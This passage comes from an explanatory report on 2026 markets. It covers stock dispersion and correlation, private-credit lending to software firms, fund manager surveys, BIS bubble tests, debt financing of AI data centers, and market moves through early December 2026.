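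Rubner found something similar using a different measure, the number of S&P 500 members that had suffered an unusually large fall within five days. In mid-February it was in the top 5% of its history. After earlier readings that high, the index had a median gain of 3.4% over the next 30 days, compared with the normal 1.8%. Outcomes also varied more than usual. The worst tenth were losses of at least 6.3%, compared with the normal 5.3%, and the best tenth were gains of at least 10.1%, compared with 6.9%. Rubner's results cover weeks and McElligott's cover a year, so both could be right.

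Xtollo reports that 115 members of the S&P 500 fell 7% or more in a single day during the eight trading days to February 13, and that such clusters had usually coincided with a fall of about 34% in the index. Those earlier crashes are a poor guide to what would happen next, because most large one-day falls happen when the whole market is crashing, while many of those in February followed a company's own results or a new AI product.

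### Why the index moved so little

An index moves less than its members when some rise while others fall. For example, an index might hold a software company and a bank in equal weights, with each share rising or falling 3% every day, equally often. The table shows how the index's volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) depends on how often the two shares move in the same direction.

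| Days on which both move the same way | Correlation | Volatility of each share | Volatility of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| Three-quarters | 0.5 | 3% | 2.6% |
| Half | 0 | 3% | 2.1% |
| One-quarter | −0.5 | 3% | 1.5% |
| None | −1 | 3% | 0% |

When the two shares always move in opposite directions, the index does not move at all, although anyone who owns only one of them still gains or loses 3% a day. If σ is the volatility of each share and ρ is their correlation, the general rule for this index is

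Volatility of the index = σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

In an index of hundreds of equally weighted shares, the index's volatility is close to the volatility of a typical share multiplied by the square root of the average correlation between shares. Tickmill puts the correlation between S&P 500 members in February at about 9 on a scale where 100 is perfect correlation, or 0.09. At that level, shares with a daily volatility of 3% produce an index with a daily volatility of only 0.9%. If the correlation rose to 0.5, the index's volatility would more than double to 2.1%, even if no individual share became more volatile.

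The BIS found this pattern in option prices, which reflect how much traders expect shares to move. It used the Cboe dispersion index, which measures the gap between the expected volatility of single shares and that of the S&P 500. The index rose between late November and early March. The VIX, which measures expected volatility for the S&P 500 alone, also rose, but by less. Traders therefore expected large moves in individual shares to continue, while McElligott's measure shows only that they had already happened. The dispersion index was near its all-time high in June, according to Morningstar (2026).

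Low correlation between sectors is evidence against a crisis in February. In a crisis, investors and lenders who need cash sell whatever they can, and most shares fall together. Investing.com calculated that the average correlation between S&P 500 sectors was 0.07 in the first weeks of 2026, compared with 0.52 in 2025. The 2026 figure comes from only about six weekly returns, so the exact number is unreliable, but the drop was large. The article suggests that a falling market with rising correlations would be the warning sign.

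On the afternoon of February 12, the S&P 500 was down 1.1% and its equal-weighted version 1.2%, so gains in other companies were no longer offsetting the losses in technology. The selling stopped the next day, but Rubner noted that S&P 500 futures had become harder to trade during such falls, with fewer orders waiting to be filled than on 95% of days in the previous two years. A large seller can push prices down further than usual in those conditions. Investors were also paying more for options that protect against a fall in the index.

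### Private credit and software companies

Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, was the most likely way for falling share prices to cause wider trouble. Most of the borrowers are medium-sized companies owned by private equity firms. The loans rarely trade, so the funds' managers estimate their value. The BIS found that such loans to companies selling software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion at the end of 2025, when they made up 19% of all direct loans.

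Lenders liked software companies because subscriptions brought in steady revenue, which AI now threatened. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026), a paper by BIS researchers, examines business development companies (BDCs), US lending funds that must publish their loans every quarter. BDCs had lent about $115 billion to software companies, roughly a fifth of their lending. About three-quarters of the software loans, by value, went to makers of general office and workflow tools, which AI can replace most directly.

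A made-up company shows how the trouble could spread. A private equity firm buys a software company for $1 billion and borrows half of the price from private credit funds at 10% interest. The company earns $70 million a year before interest and pays $50 million in interest. Then investors cut the value of similar listed companies by 30%, so this one is worth about $700 million. The lenders have lost nothing yet, but their safety margin has shrunk from $500 million to $200 million. When the loan comes due, if new lenders will still lend only half of the company's value, they will offer $350 million and the owner must find the other $150 million.

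If customers then turn to AI and earnings fall by a third, to about $47 million, the company can no longer pay its interest. The lenders may let it add the unpaid interest to the debt, an arrangement called payment in kind. This postpones a default but leaves the company owing more.

Investors in the funds may withdraw their money before any borrowers default. Some funds allow withdrawals every quarter, usually up to a total of 5% of the fund's assets. If a manager still values a loan at $100 and investors suspect it is worth $90, those who leave first get the higher price and those who stay bear the loss, so everyone has a reason to leave early. The fund can pay them by using its cash, borrowing from a bank or selling loans, but each leaves it with less to lend.

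At that point the damage can reach companies that have nothing to do with software. A sound manufacturer whose loan is coming due may find that its usual lender has no money to lend. If this happened to many borrowers at once, it would be a financial crisis. Investors who could not get their money out of a private credit fund might sell shares and bonds instead, which would spread the losses to public markets.

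### How far the trouble had spread

The early stages were visible by February. Ford and Reinicke report that more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies fell to distressed prices in the four weeks to early February. Traders usually call a loan distressed when its price is below 80 cents on the dollar. These loans were in a Bloomberg index and traded between investors, so they were not private credit, but their prices suggested that private loans to similar companies might be worth less than managers estimated. The total was only about 1% of the market for such traded loans, which FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) puts at $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. (The FSB, or Financial Stability Board, coordinates financial regulators from many countries.)

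Shares of listed lenders known as business development companies (BDCs) also fell. According to the BIS, they lost about 10% on average between October and February, while software shares lost almost 30%. BDC shares also traded at a growing discount to the stated value of the loans behind them, which suggests that investors doubted those values. BDCs with more software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than the others.

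Avalos and colleagues, writing in July, found almost the opposite, that BDCs with many software loans were no cheaper relative to their dividends than other BDCs. But they sorted the BDCs by their software lending in 2020, and their loan data end in December 2025, so they could easily have missed a discount on funds that had lent to software companies more recently. The BIS's earlier comparison is better evidence about February because it sorted BDCs by their loans in the third quarter of 2025 and followed prices into March.

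Kamakura reports that in February Blue Owl permanently stopped investors from redeeming their shares in one of its funds, and that a fund managed by Apollo cut its dividend and lowered the value of its loans. More funds restricted withdrawals in the following weeks, which drew Congress's attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Credit Funds Redemption Restrictions* (2026). The limits keep a fund from having to sell loans quickly, but the FSB thought they might also have encouraged more investors to ask for their money back.

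Actual defaults were much rarer. Avalos and colleagues found that less than 1% of BDCs' software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than for their other loans. That figure predates the February selling, and payment in kind can hide problems for a long time. The BIS found that traded loans to riskier companies had become more expensive by early March and that new lending in the riskiest parts of the market had fallen well below its earlier peaks. But a fall in new lending can also mean that fewer companies want to borrow.

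### How large the losses could be

The European Central Bank's *Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026) simulated a severe shock in which 30% of loans to software companies default and lenders lose 80% of each one. Applied to the $500 billion of private loans, those assumptions give

$500 billion × 0.30 × 0.80 = $120 billion

Shareholders in the S&P 500's software and services companies lost about eight times as much between January 28 and February 5. A smaller loss can do more harm if it falls on lenders that have borrowed heavily. But BDCs borrow much less relative to their own money than banks do, and US law limits how much they can borrow.

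In the simulation, euro-area banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity. By far the largest losses, mostly at insurers and pension funds, come from a further assumption that share prices fall 30% and high-yield bonds fall 25%. The simulation therefore shows that a general panic could hurt these institutions, but not that software defaults would cause one.

Cera and colleagues also compare private credit with US subprime mortgages, the risky home loans at the center of the 2008 crisis. The two markets were about the same size in dollars, but private credit equaled 4.7% of US economic output in 2024, while subprime mortgages equaled 10.9% in 2006. Private credit funds rely less on short-term borrowing, which lenders can withdraw overnight.

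Banks' links to private credit are harder to measure. The FSB's members counted about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, while commercial data suggest more than twice as much. Either amount is small relative to banks' total assets. But a software company often borrows from many funds, and five banks provide 63% of bank lending to BDCs, so losses could hit many funds at once and fall heavily on a few banks. In May the FSB reported isolated defaults and withdrawals but no system-wide stress. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) had listed private credit among growing risks that might be less urgent than high government debt.

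Gradual losses seem more likely than a sudden run, as GlobalCapital's *In the software meltdown, it's not the liquidity, stupid* argued. Listed business development companies (BDCs) hold most of the BDC loans to software companies, and their shareholders can sell their shares but cannot withdraw money from the fund. Only about a quarter of the loans are in funds that must pay departing investors. Most software companies also have several years before they must repay their loans, so some could keep paying interest long after their customers begin to leave.

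## Warnings of an asset bubble in February 2026

Shares can be badly overpriced while borrowers are still repaying their loans, so calm credit markets did not rule out a bubble. Economists usually define a bubble as a price well above what an asset's future income justifies, which buyers pay because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Nobody knows that income in advance, so some researchers study how the price moves instead. The BIS's *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025) describes bubbles as rapid, accelerating rises in price followed by sharp falls.

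People who warned of a bubble in February made at least three different claims: that shares in AI companies cost too much, that companies were spending too much on AI, and that many assets, from ordinary shares to gold and silver, were overpriced at once. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, Amazon could spend most of its $200 billion budget on data centers nobody needs, and its shares would still be fairly priced if investors had already allowed for the loss.

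### Bank of America's survey of fund managers

Bank of America surveys professional investors every month about what they own and what worries them. The February survey ran from February 6, when the Dow first closed above 50,000, to February 12, when the whole market fell. Michael Hartnett's team published the results on February 17.

News reports gave two different sample sizes for Bank of America's February survey. Masoni, in *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting*, reports 162 managers with $440 billion, while Mace News' *BofA Global Research Fund Manager Survey* (2026) reports 190 with $512 billion. Both are probably correct, with 190 investors taking part and 162 of them answering the global questions. The bank asks some questions about the world and others about particular regions, and not everyone answers both sets. In May 2026, 200 people took part,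 of whom 170 answered the global questions and 92 the regional ones (Shah, *Asia Fund Manager Survey*, 2026). BofA Merrill Lynch (2013) broke down its sample the same way.

The figures in the table come from Mace News, Henderson's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026), and Cingari's *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows* (2026). Investors are overweight in an asset if they hold more of it than a benchmark does. "Net" means the percentage of investors who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight.

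| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Cash as a share of portfolios | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Net overweight in global shares | 48% | 48% |
| Net overweight in US shares | −3% | −22% |
| Net overweight in emerging-market shares | 40% | 49% |
| Net overweight in technology shares | 19% | 5% |
| Net overweight in bonds | −35% | −40% |
| Named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk | 27% | 25% |
| Want companies to increase capital spending | 34% | 20% |
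| Want companies to strengthen their balance sheets | 26% | 35% |

Thirty-five percent of managers thought companies were investing too much, the highest share in two decades of data. *February 2026 Bank of America Global Fund Manager Survey* (atranicapital, 2026) gives this as a net figure, which would mean that more than 35% thought so and a few thought companies were investing too little. Cingari describes the answer as a verdict on AI spending, but other accounts describe the question as being about companies' investment in general. The 35% in the last row of the table comes from a separate question about what companies should do with their cash.

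In February, 25% of the managers surveyed named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. Inflation followed at 20%, and a disorderly rise in bond yields at 17%. In January, 27% had chosen an AI bubble, but geopolitical conflict ranked higher at 28%. The AI bubble moved into first place because worry about geopolitics faded. Its two-point drop amounts to only about three people in a sample of 162, so fear of an AI bubble hardly changed during the worst month for software shares in years.

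When asked whether AI shares were in a bubble, 44% of the managers said yes and 45% said no. They most often named private equity and private credit as the likeliest source of a credit crisis (43%), followed by AI spending by the hyperscalers (30%). Henderson mentions only the 30%, which makes AI spending look like the managers' main concern about credit.

### How managers could be bullish and worried

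Bank of America called the managers "uber-bullish", or extremely optimistic. Its gauge of their mood, based on cash, shareholdings and growth expectations, was at its highest since June 2021. More than a third expected a boom, with both growth and inflation above normal. Their cash holdings were just above January's record low. Reuters' *Global Investors Hit 'Hyper-Bull' As Hedging Collapses, Says BofA Survey* (2026) reported that in January investors held less protection against a fall in share prices than at any time since 2018.

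The optimists and the worriers were partly different people, which explains part of the contradiction. Three-quarters of the managers chose some other tail risk, and nearly half saw no bubble in AI shares. A manager who names an AI bubble as the greatest danger may also think it unlikely. Suppose a manager sees an 80% chance that shares will gain 15% over the next year and a 20% chance that a bubble will burst and cost 25%. The expected return is 7%, more than cash would pay, so the manager buys shares despite worrying about the bubble.

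The managers had also moved toward shares they thought would suffer less, while keeping their total holdings of shares steady. They made their largest cut to technology since March 2025 and bought energy, materials and consumer staples. Baxter reports that managers of some widely followed global funds had already backed away from the Magnificent Seven because of AI spending. Managers who think Microsoft is wasting money can still reasonably be enthusiastic about companies in other industries, such as European banks.

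This only works if a fall in AI shares doesn't pull down the rest of the market. Hartnett's team warned that further gains would be harder when everyone had already positioned for them, since investors with little cash can't buy much more. The team's separate gauge of investor sentiment had signaled "sell" since mid-December. The S&P 500 barely moved over the first ten weeks of that signal, which neither supports nor discredits the indicator.

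In S&P Global's survey from the first week of February, which asked about US shares, fund managers' appetite for risk fell from 41% to 13%. This is consistent with Bank of America's survey, in which managers were optimistic about the rest of the world but had also turned against US shares.

The fund managers' cash holdings rose to 4.3% in March, the largest jump since the start of the pandemic. WealthBriefingAsia's *Investors Retreat From Risk, Move Into Cash* (2026) attributes the rise to war in the Middle East, not to AI. In June the managers were "steadfastly bullish" again but still worried about a bubble, according to Baxter's *Why fund managers are still bullish* (2026).

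### Price-earnings ratios

A share's price-earnings ratio is its price divided by the company's annual profit per share. In early March the BIS found that the ratio for the broad US market was above its historical norm and approaching the levels of the dot-com bubble. The ratios of the biggest technology companies were comparatively lower, after their shares had lagged for several months.

This is better evidence that the whole market was expensive than that AI shares in particular were, and it is consistent with Rothschild & Co's finding that technology shares worldwide had become cheaper than industrial shares, relative to profits. But the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that in December 2025 the Bank called valuations "particularly stretched" for companies focused on AI. By February, those companies' share prices had fallen and their profits had grown.

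However, price-earnings ratios make companies look cheap during an investment boom. Suppose a technology company would have earned $50 billion in cash this year, but it buys $60 billion of servers and spreads the cost over six years in its accounts. Only $10 billion of the cost counts in the first year, so the company reports a profit of $40 billion even though it spent $10 billion more than it took in.

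The company that sold the servers reports the whole $60 billion as revenue immediately. If both companies are in the S&P 500, the index's combined profits rise during the boom, and its price-earnings ratio is lower than it would be if the buyer had to deduct the full cost at once. When the buying stops, the seller loses that revenue, but the buyer must keep deducting $10 billion a year. The Magnificent Seven include some of the largest buyers and Nvidia, the largest seller, so their moderate ratios are less reassuring than they seem.

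In June the BIS used a measure that depends less on a single year's profit. It calculated how fast the largest companies' profits would have to grow to justify their share prices, and compared that with their past growth. In a simple version that assumes steady growth, if a company pays its shareholders 2% of its share price each year and they require a 9% return, the payments must grow 7% a year indefinitely, which is faster than the economy normally grows. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) found that the growth rates built into prices were well above recent history, and often higher than even the technology companies had achieved when they were younger and smaller.

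The BIS also found that investors in the largest US shares were accepting much less extra return for their risk than before the pandemic, but the same was true of shares in most sectors and countries. Here too, the evidence that shares in general were expensive is stronger than the evidence for a bubble confined to AI.

### The BIS test for explosive prices

The BIS's December 2025 study avoided the question of what shares ought to be worth. Its authors, Giulio Cornelli, Marco Lombardi and Andreas Schrimpf, looked only at how prices had moved. They used a statistical test based on an equation like this one:

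Δpₜ = α + β × pₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here pₜ₋₁ is last month's price (usually its logarithm), Δpₜ is the change since then, α is a constant and εₜ is random noise. If β is zero, the next change does not depend on the price level, which is roughly how share prices normally behave. If β is negative, a high price tends to fall back. If β is positive, each rise makes the next one larger, and the price is "explosive".

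An explosive price soon rises at a rate it can't sustain. If β is 0.1, and ignoring the constant and the noise, a price that rises 1% in the first month rises 1.1% in the second and about 9% in the 24th.

The test measures how far the estimate of β is above zero, relative to its margin of error. A bubble that began last year would be hard to detect in 50 years of mostly ordinary prices, so the researchers fix the end date and repeat the calculation with many different starting dates. They keep the largest result:

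BSADFₜ = the maximum, over all starting dates s, of (estimated β from s to t) / (its standard error)

If this number exceeds a critical value, they conclude that the price is explosive at date t. Then they move the end date forward and start again. Trying many starting dates makes it more likely that one gives a high result by chance, so the critical value must be higher than for a single calculation.

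Both the S&P 500 and gold had passed their critical values in the months before December 2025. Gold had done so before its fall in 1980, and US shares before the dot-com bust, but the two had not been explosive at the same time in at least 50 years. Tooze explains in *The malign coincidence revisited* that this was odd because people usually buy shares when they are optimistic and gold when they fear a catastrophe.

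This supports the claim that many assets were inflated at once, but it is weak evidence about AI shares because the BIS tested the S&P 500 as a whole. The test also ignores profits. Share prices should rise faster and faster if profits do, and the earnings of AI-related companies had more than doubled in three years. Gold has no profits to explain its rise, although investors who expected inflation or political trouble might have had good reasons to pay more for it.

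The test does not show when a price will fall. The BIS found that high readings usually came before poor returns, but the delay before prices fell varied and was sometimes long, and investors who bought early in a bubble could still make money. There have also been very few bubbles to check the test against. The study cites the economist Eugene Fama's argument that there is no reliable evidence anyone can predict falls after large rises.

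The BIS was also concerned that individual investors had been putting money into funds that hold US shares and gold, while institutions had been taking money out of US shares and keeping their gold holdings flat. Another concern was that gold funds had traded for more than the value of their gold since the start of 2025, a sign that people were buying shares in them faster than the funds could add gold.

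### The debt behind AI spending

By early 2026 the largest technology companies were borrowing because their spending plans were growing faster than the cash their businesses generated. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) estimate in *Financing the AI boom* that spending on data centers and chip factories had reached about 1% of US economic output by mid-2025. Adding other computer equipment and software brings the total to 5%, above the peak in 2000.

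Bonds are the largest source of borrowed money, but some of the debt is harder to see. Suppose a separate company owns a $10 billion data center. Investors, including a hyperscaler with a minority stake, put in $2 billion, and private credit funds and insurers lend the other $8 billion. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and its rent repays the lenders. It owes that rent even if demand for AI disappoints, much as it would owe interest on a bond, but most of the $8 billion never counts as its own debt. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". Hyperscalers also guarantee some of these loans, so a failed project could leave them with a bill that investors had not expected.

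Private credit funds have lent more than $200 billion to companies in AI and related fields, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. These loans made up nearly 8% of the funds' lending, and Aldasoro and colleagues expect them to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The borrowers paid about 6.2 percentage points above a standard short-term rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. Lenders therefore treated AI companies as about as risky as other private borrowers, while shareholders paid prices that implied exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were expecting too much.

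A third possibility is that neither lenders nor shareholders may be making a mistake, because they are paid differently. Suppose the owners of an AI company invest $40 million and borrow $60 million, and the company has an even chance of being worth $300 million or only $50 million. Ignoring interest, the lenders get back $60 million or $50 million, so they risk a loss with no chance of a large gain. The owners get $240 million or nothing, which is worth $120 million on average, three times what they put in. Ordinary or even high interest rates can therefore accompany very high share prices. The borrowers in this comparison were also mostly much smaller than Microsoft or Amazon.

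The BIS's June report gives a stronger reason to think that companies were overspending. The hyperscalers may believe that only a few of them will dominate AI, so each spends heavily to avoid losing. Together they can overspend even if none of them is foolish or too optimistic. Suppose five companies each have a one-in-five chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion. That chance is worth $200 billion to each company, so each might spend up to that amount. Together they would spend $1 trillion, and the industry would gain nothing even if AI succeeded completely. If the market turned out to be worth half as much, they would lose $500 billion in total.

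In the same report, the BIS put spending by the five largest hyperscalers at more than $1 trillion in 2025 and 2026 combined. Shortages of electricity and advanced chips could worsen the problem, because companies sign long contracts to secure supplies and must pay even if they do not find customers.

Money also circulates within the industry. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker then reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment. In a July study quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul found that a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and that debt and circular deals add to the danger.

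The AI boom was not unusually large relative to the economy. Aldasoro and colleagues found it about as large as the US shale oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the rise in technology investment during the dot-com years. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s was more than five times as large. Economic growth usually slowed by more than one percentage point after such booms ended. A boom's size is a poor predictor of the slowdown, since the sharpest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, one of the smaller ones.

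### Silver, gold and bitcoin

Silver, gold and bitcoin all fell sharply early in 2026, which made it easier to believe that a single bubble was bursting. The table gives BIS figures for the falls, along with explanations.

| | Fall | Period | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | About 30% | One day in late January | Forced sales after speculative buying |
| Gold | Less than silver | Late January | The same, less extreme |
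| Bitcoin | About 50% | From its 2025 high to early 2026 | Investors leaving growth assets, with forced sales |
| Software shares | Almost 30% | October to February | Fear that AI would replace software |

The price of silver had doubled in 2025 and risen more than 50% in January 2026 before its largest one-day fall since the 1980s. The fall came as uncertainty about who would lead the Federal Reserve ended, but the BIS thought no change in the economy could explain a fall that large.

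Exchange-traded funds that use borrowed money made the fall worse. A fund with $100 million of its own money that promises twice the daily return on silver must hold $200 million of silver contracts. If silver drops 30%, the fund loses $60 million, leaving it with $40 million of its own money and $140 million of contracts. It should now hold only twice $40 million, or $80 million, so it has to sell $60 million of contracts the same day. Exchanges also demanded larger deposits from people trading silver with borrowed money, and many small traders had to sell.

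Software shares were already falling by then, so the timing does not rule out a common cause. Expectations of higher interest rates could be one, because they would lead investors to pay less for growth shares and for gold, which earns no interest. But long-term US yields hardly moved over the winter, and chipmakers, which are also growth shares, did much better than software companies.

Technology trading from January 30 to February 5 was the opposite of what one would expect if losses on silver had forced people to sell software shares. Individual investors had driven the rise in silver, while institutions held steady or sold. But Nasdaq's records for those days show individuals buying technology shares and institutions selling them.

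Bitcoin is more closely connected to technology shares. The BIS describes its fall as part of a general move out of growth assets that followed the drop in those shares. If that is right, the drop helped bring bitcoin down. John Rapley suggested in UnHerd that investors in cryptocurrencies and private equity could also push down other assets by selling them to cover their debts. This probably happened on some days, such as February 12, when shares, metals and cryptocurrencies all fell, but it does not explain why software shares lost so much more than others.

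Silver is the best example of a bubble that burst early in 2026, because its price rose faster and faster, then collapsed for no obvious economic reason. Whether gold was a bubble is less clear. Half of the fund managers Bank of America surveyed in February called it the most crowded investment, but only 31% thought it was overvalued, and on average the managers expected it to peak near $6,200 an ounce, about 23% above the price at the time. By November 3 gold had dropped roughly 22% from that February price, to about $3,938 (Financial News, *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?*, 2026).

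### Was an AI bubble bursting?

Hartnett and Rapley both worried about AI spending in February, but for different reasons. Hartnett wrote that capital spending was "too hot right now" and argued more broadly that when nearly all investors are optimistic and have already bought, disappointing news can push prices down a long way. This applies to every kind of share, whether or not AI turns out to be useful.

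Rapley described two competing stories. The first, which he traced to bloggers and writers in Silicon Valley, was that AI is so powerful that it will ruin software companies, so investors should own chipmakers such as Nvidia. The second came from New York brokerages, which had begun to doubt that AI would transform the world and thought that data-center builders might have to cut back. Rapley did not choose between them, but noted that the second could explain why Meta, Alphabet and Oracle had struggled and why investors were moving money out of the United States. However, much of that money went into Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers, which investors who doubted AI would have avoided.

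Only the brokerages' account describes a bubble in AI. Michael O'Rourke of Jonestrading held nearly the opposite view, that software shares fell because investors had finally seen AI do what people had long predicted. A bubble normally bursts when buyers lose faith in what they have been buying. The success of railways might make canal shares collapse, but it would not do the same to railway shares.

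The February fall in software, legal publishing and freight brokerage shares was not the bursting of an AI bubble. If it had been, chipmakers should have fallen furthest, companies should have cut their spending plans and lenders should have stopped financing data centers. But chipmakers did much better than software companies. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had all raised their spending plans, and hyperscalers could still borrow at low rates.

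A technology can work and still ruin its investors. The BIS's June report compares the AI boom with the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, the enthusiasm for electricity in the 1920s and the dot-com years. Each began with a breakthrough, attracted more money than the eventual profits could repay, and ended in a recession. Evidence that Claude can review contracts does not show that Amazon will earn a good return on $200 billion of investment. Convincing demonstrations might even encourage overspending, because they make it easier to raise money.

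Microsoft and Amazon shares fell after investors saw how much the companies were spending, which fits the claim about overspending much better than O'Rourke's explanation. But doubts about returns can lower a share price even when there is no bubble.

### Later warnings from the BIS and the Bank of England

Central banks kept warning about AI for the rest of 2026, but shifted their emphasis from share prices toward debt. In June the BIS worried most that disappointing profits could cause lenders to withdraw suddenly and turn the investment boom into a long slump. It noted that the engineering and construction firms that build data centers have much weaker finances than the companies that hire them. It also warned that a fall in share prices would reduce spending more than in the past, because shares now make up more of American households' wealth. US companies account for about 64% of a leading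 index of world shares, so the losses would spread abroad.

In July, Milliken and Seers reported a similar warning in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. On November 26 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. The Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion.

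The Bank also thought so much borrowing might be pushing up interest rates around the world, which could hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. In the earlier example of a $25 share, if higher interest rates raised the return investors require from 9% to 9.5%, the value would fall to about $22, with no change in the company's business.

The November report followed a week in which Nasdaq Composite companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value, several times February's losses, before recovering part of it. The Bank of England still thought share prices looked high on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expected from AI, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Hedge funds had worsened the falls by reducing their borrowing, but the damage to other markets was limited.

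These warnings were of little use for deciding when to sell. On November 3, before that week's losses, the S&P 500 was at about 7,573, roughly 11% higher than in mid-February and close to the 7,700 that UBS had forecast for the end of the year. The Bank was describing how much damage a fall in share prices could do, and the growth in AI debt since February had increased the potential damage, whether or not shares were in a bubble.

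## March to December 2026: war, an AI rebound and new splits

On Saturday, February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Share prices fell around the world when markets reopened. Investors who had spent February switching between groups of shares now wanted to hold fewer shares overall. In Bank of America's survey, fund managers' cash holdings rose from 3.4% of their portfolios in February to 4.3% in March.

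Most of that increase must have come from selling. Falling prices also raise cash's share of a portfolio, but the managers' other holdings would have had to drop about 22% to push cash from 3.4% to 4.3% without any sales, and markets fell much less than that. Investors stay in shares during a rotation, so the managers' selling in March was not a rotation.

US technology shares briefly became a refuge, weeks after investors had been selling them. Oil probably explains part of the change. Brent crude, the international benchmark, has swung between roughly $72 and $114 a barrel since the attack, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). An airline with a $2.5 billion fuel bill and a $500 million profit would lose the whole profit if fuel cost 20% more, while a company that designs chips or sells software uses hardly any fuel.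 Technology shares had also become cheaper than industrial shares, relative to profits.

Any help this gave software companies did not rescue their quarter. US software shares finished March with their worst quarter since 2008.

### Chipmakers recover without software

In April, 13 companies, all tied to AI, supplied half of the gain in world share prices. A few very large companies can contribute this much even when the rest of the market is also rising. For example, if 13 companies make up 20% of the world market and rise 20%, they add four percentage points to a world index, the same amount that the other 80% of the market adds by rising 5%.

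Chip shares rose sharply that spring. On April 15 the Nasdaq Composite closed above its October 2025 record, at least 5.7% higher than at the end of February. In February, by contrast, about two-thirds of the companies in the S&P 500 were beating the index.

The gap between chipmakers and software companies therefore outlasted February, but the gap between technology and the rest of the market did not. The table compares the main indexes' performance before and after the end of February. The 2026 starting levels come from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026), and the December 4 closing levels come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

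| | Start of the year to February 27 | February 27 to December 4 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | +1.9% | +3.6% | +5.6% |
| S&P 500 | +0.5% | +6.1% | +6.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.5% | +6.7% | +4.1% |

In early December the Dow was still ahead of the Nasdaq Composite for the year, but only because of its lead in the first two months. The Nasdaq has done better since the end of February, despite a severe fall in November.

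Small companies held their lead for longer. The Russell 2000 was more than 12 percentage points ahead of the S&P 500 at the end of June. By November 25 the Russell 2000 was up 9.0% for the year and the S&P 500 was up 4.9%, so the lead had shrunk by about two-thirds in five months.

### The Dow's summer records

On June 4 the Dow rose 874 points, or 1.7%, to a record, and the Russell 2000 gained 1.4%, while the Nasdaq Composite slipped 0.1%. Banks, small companies and other shares left behind by the enthusiasm for AI led the gains, according to *The Dow leaps to a record as oil prices ease* (Associated Press, 2026). The Dow set more records in July, again on days when shares outside AI led the market.

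These records looked like those of February but came in a much stronger market. The S&P 500 had risen on 10 of the previous 11 trading days and had been at a record two days earlier. On June 4, investors were broadening the rally to other companies without abandoning the AI shares that had led it since April.

The Dow also changed that month, when Alphabet joined on June 29. It then held five of the Magnificent Seven instead of four, which made it a slightly worse measure of how companies outside AI were doing.

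### What the war did to the rotation

Nobody can be sure how the rotation would have ended without the war, because many of the companies investors had bought over the winter were vulnerable to expensive oil. Airlines and manufacturers pay more for energy, and their customers have less left to spend. Energy companies were the exception, so the many managers who had bought energy shares in February to get away from AI owned the sector with the most to gain from a war in the Persian Gulf.

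The war also affected interest rates. In January investors had hoped for at least two more cuts in 2026. Instead, expensive oil pushed up inflation, and in September the Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time in more than three years, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.10% on February 12 to 4.47% on June 4 and 5.02% on December 4. Higher rates hurt small companies directly because more of their debt has floating rates.

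The June 4 record suggests that the war had been holding these shares back. Brent fell 2.8% that day, bond yields dipped, and the banks and small companies that had led in January led again. One day is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that the rotation would have lasted longer without the war.

However, analysts raised their forecasts for technology companies' first-quarter profits by about ten percentage points between January and April, for reasons that had little to do with Iran. Technology shares would therefore probably have rebounded even without the war, though cyclical and small companies might have kept up with them better.

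### November: AI shares fall and the Dow follows

The S&P 500 set its last record in October. By November 20 it had fallen more than 10%, to about 6,910, so the record must have been above 7,678. Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026) attributes both the record and most of the decline to companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom.

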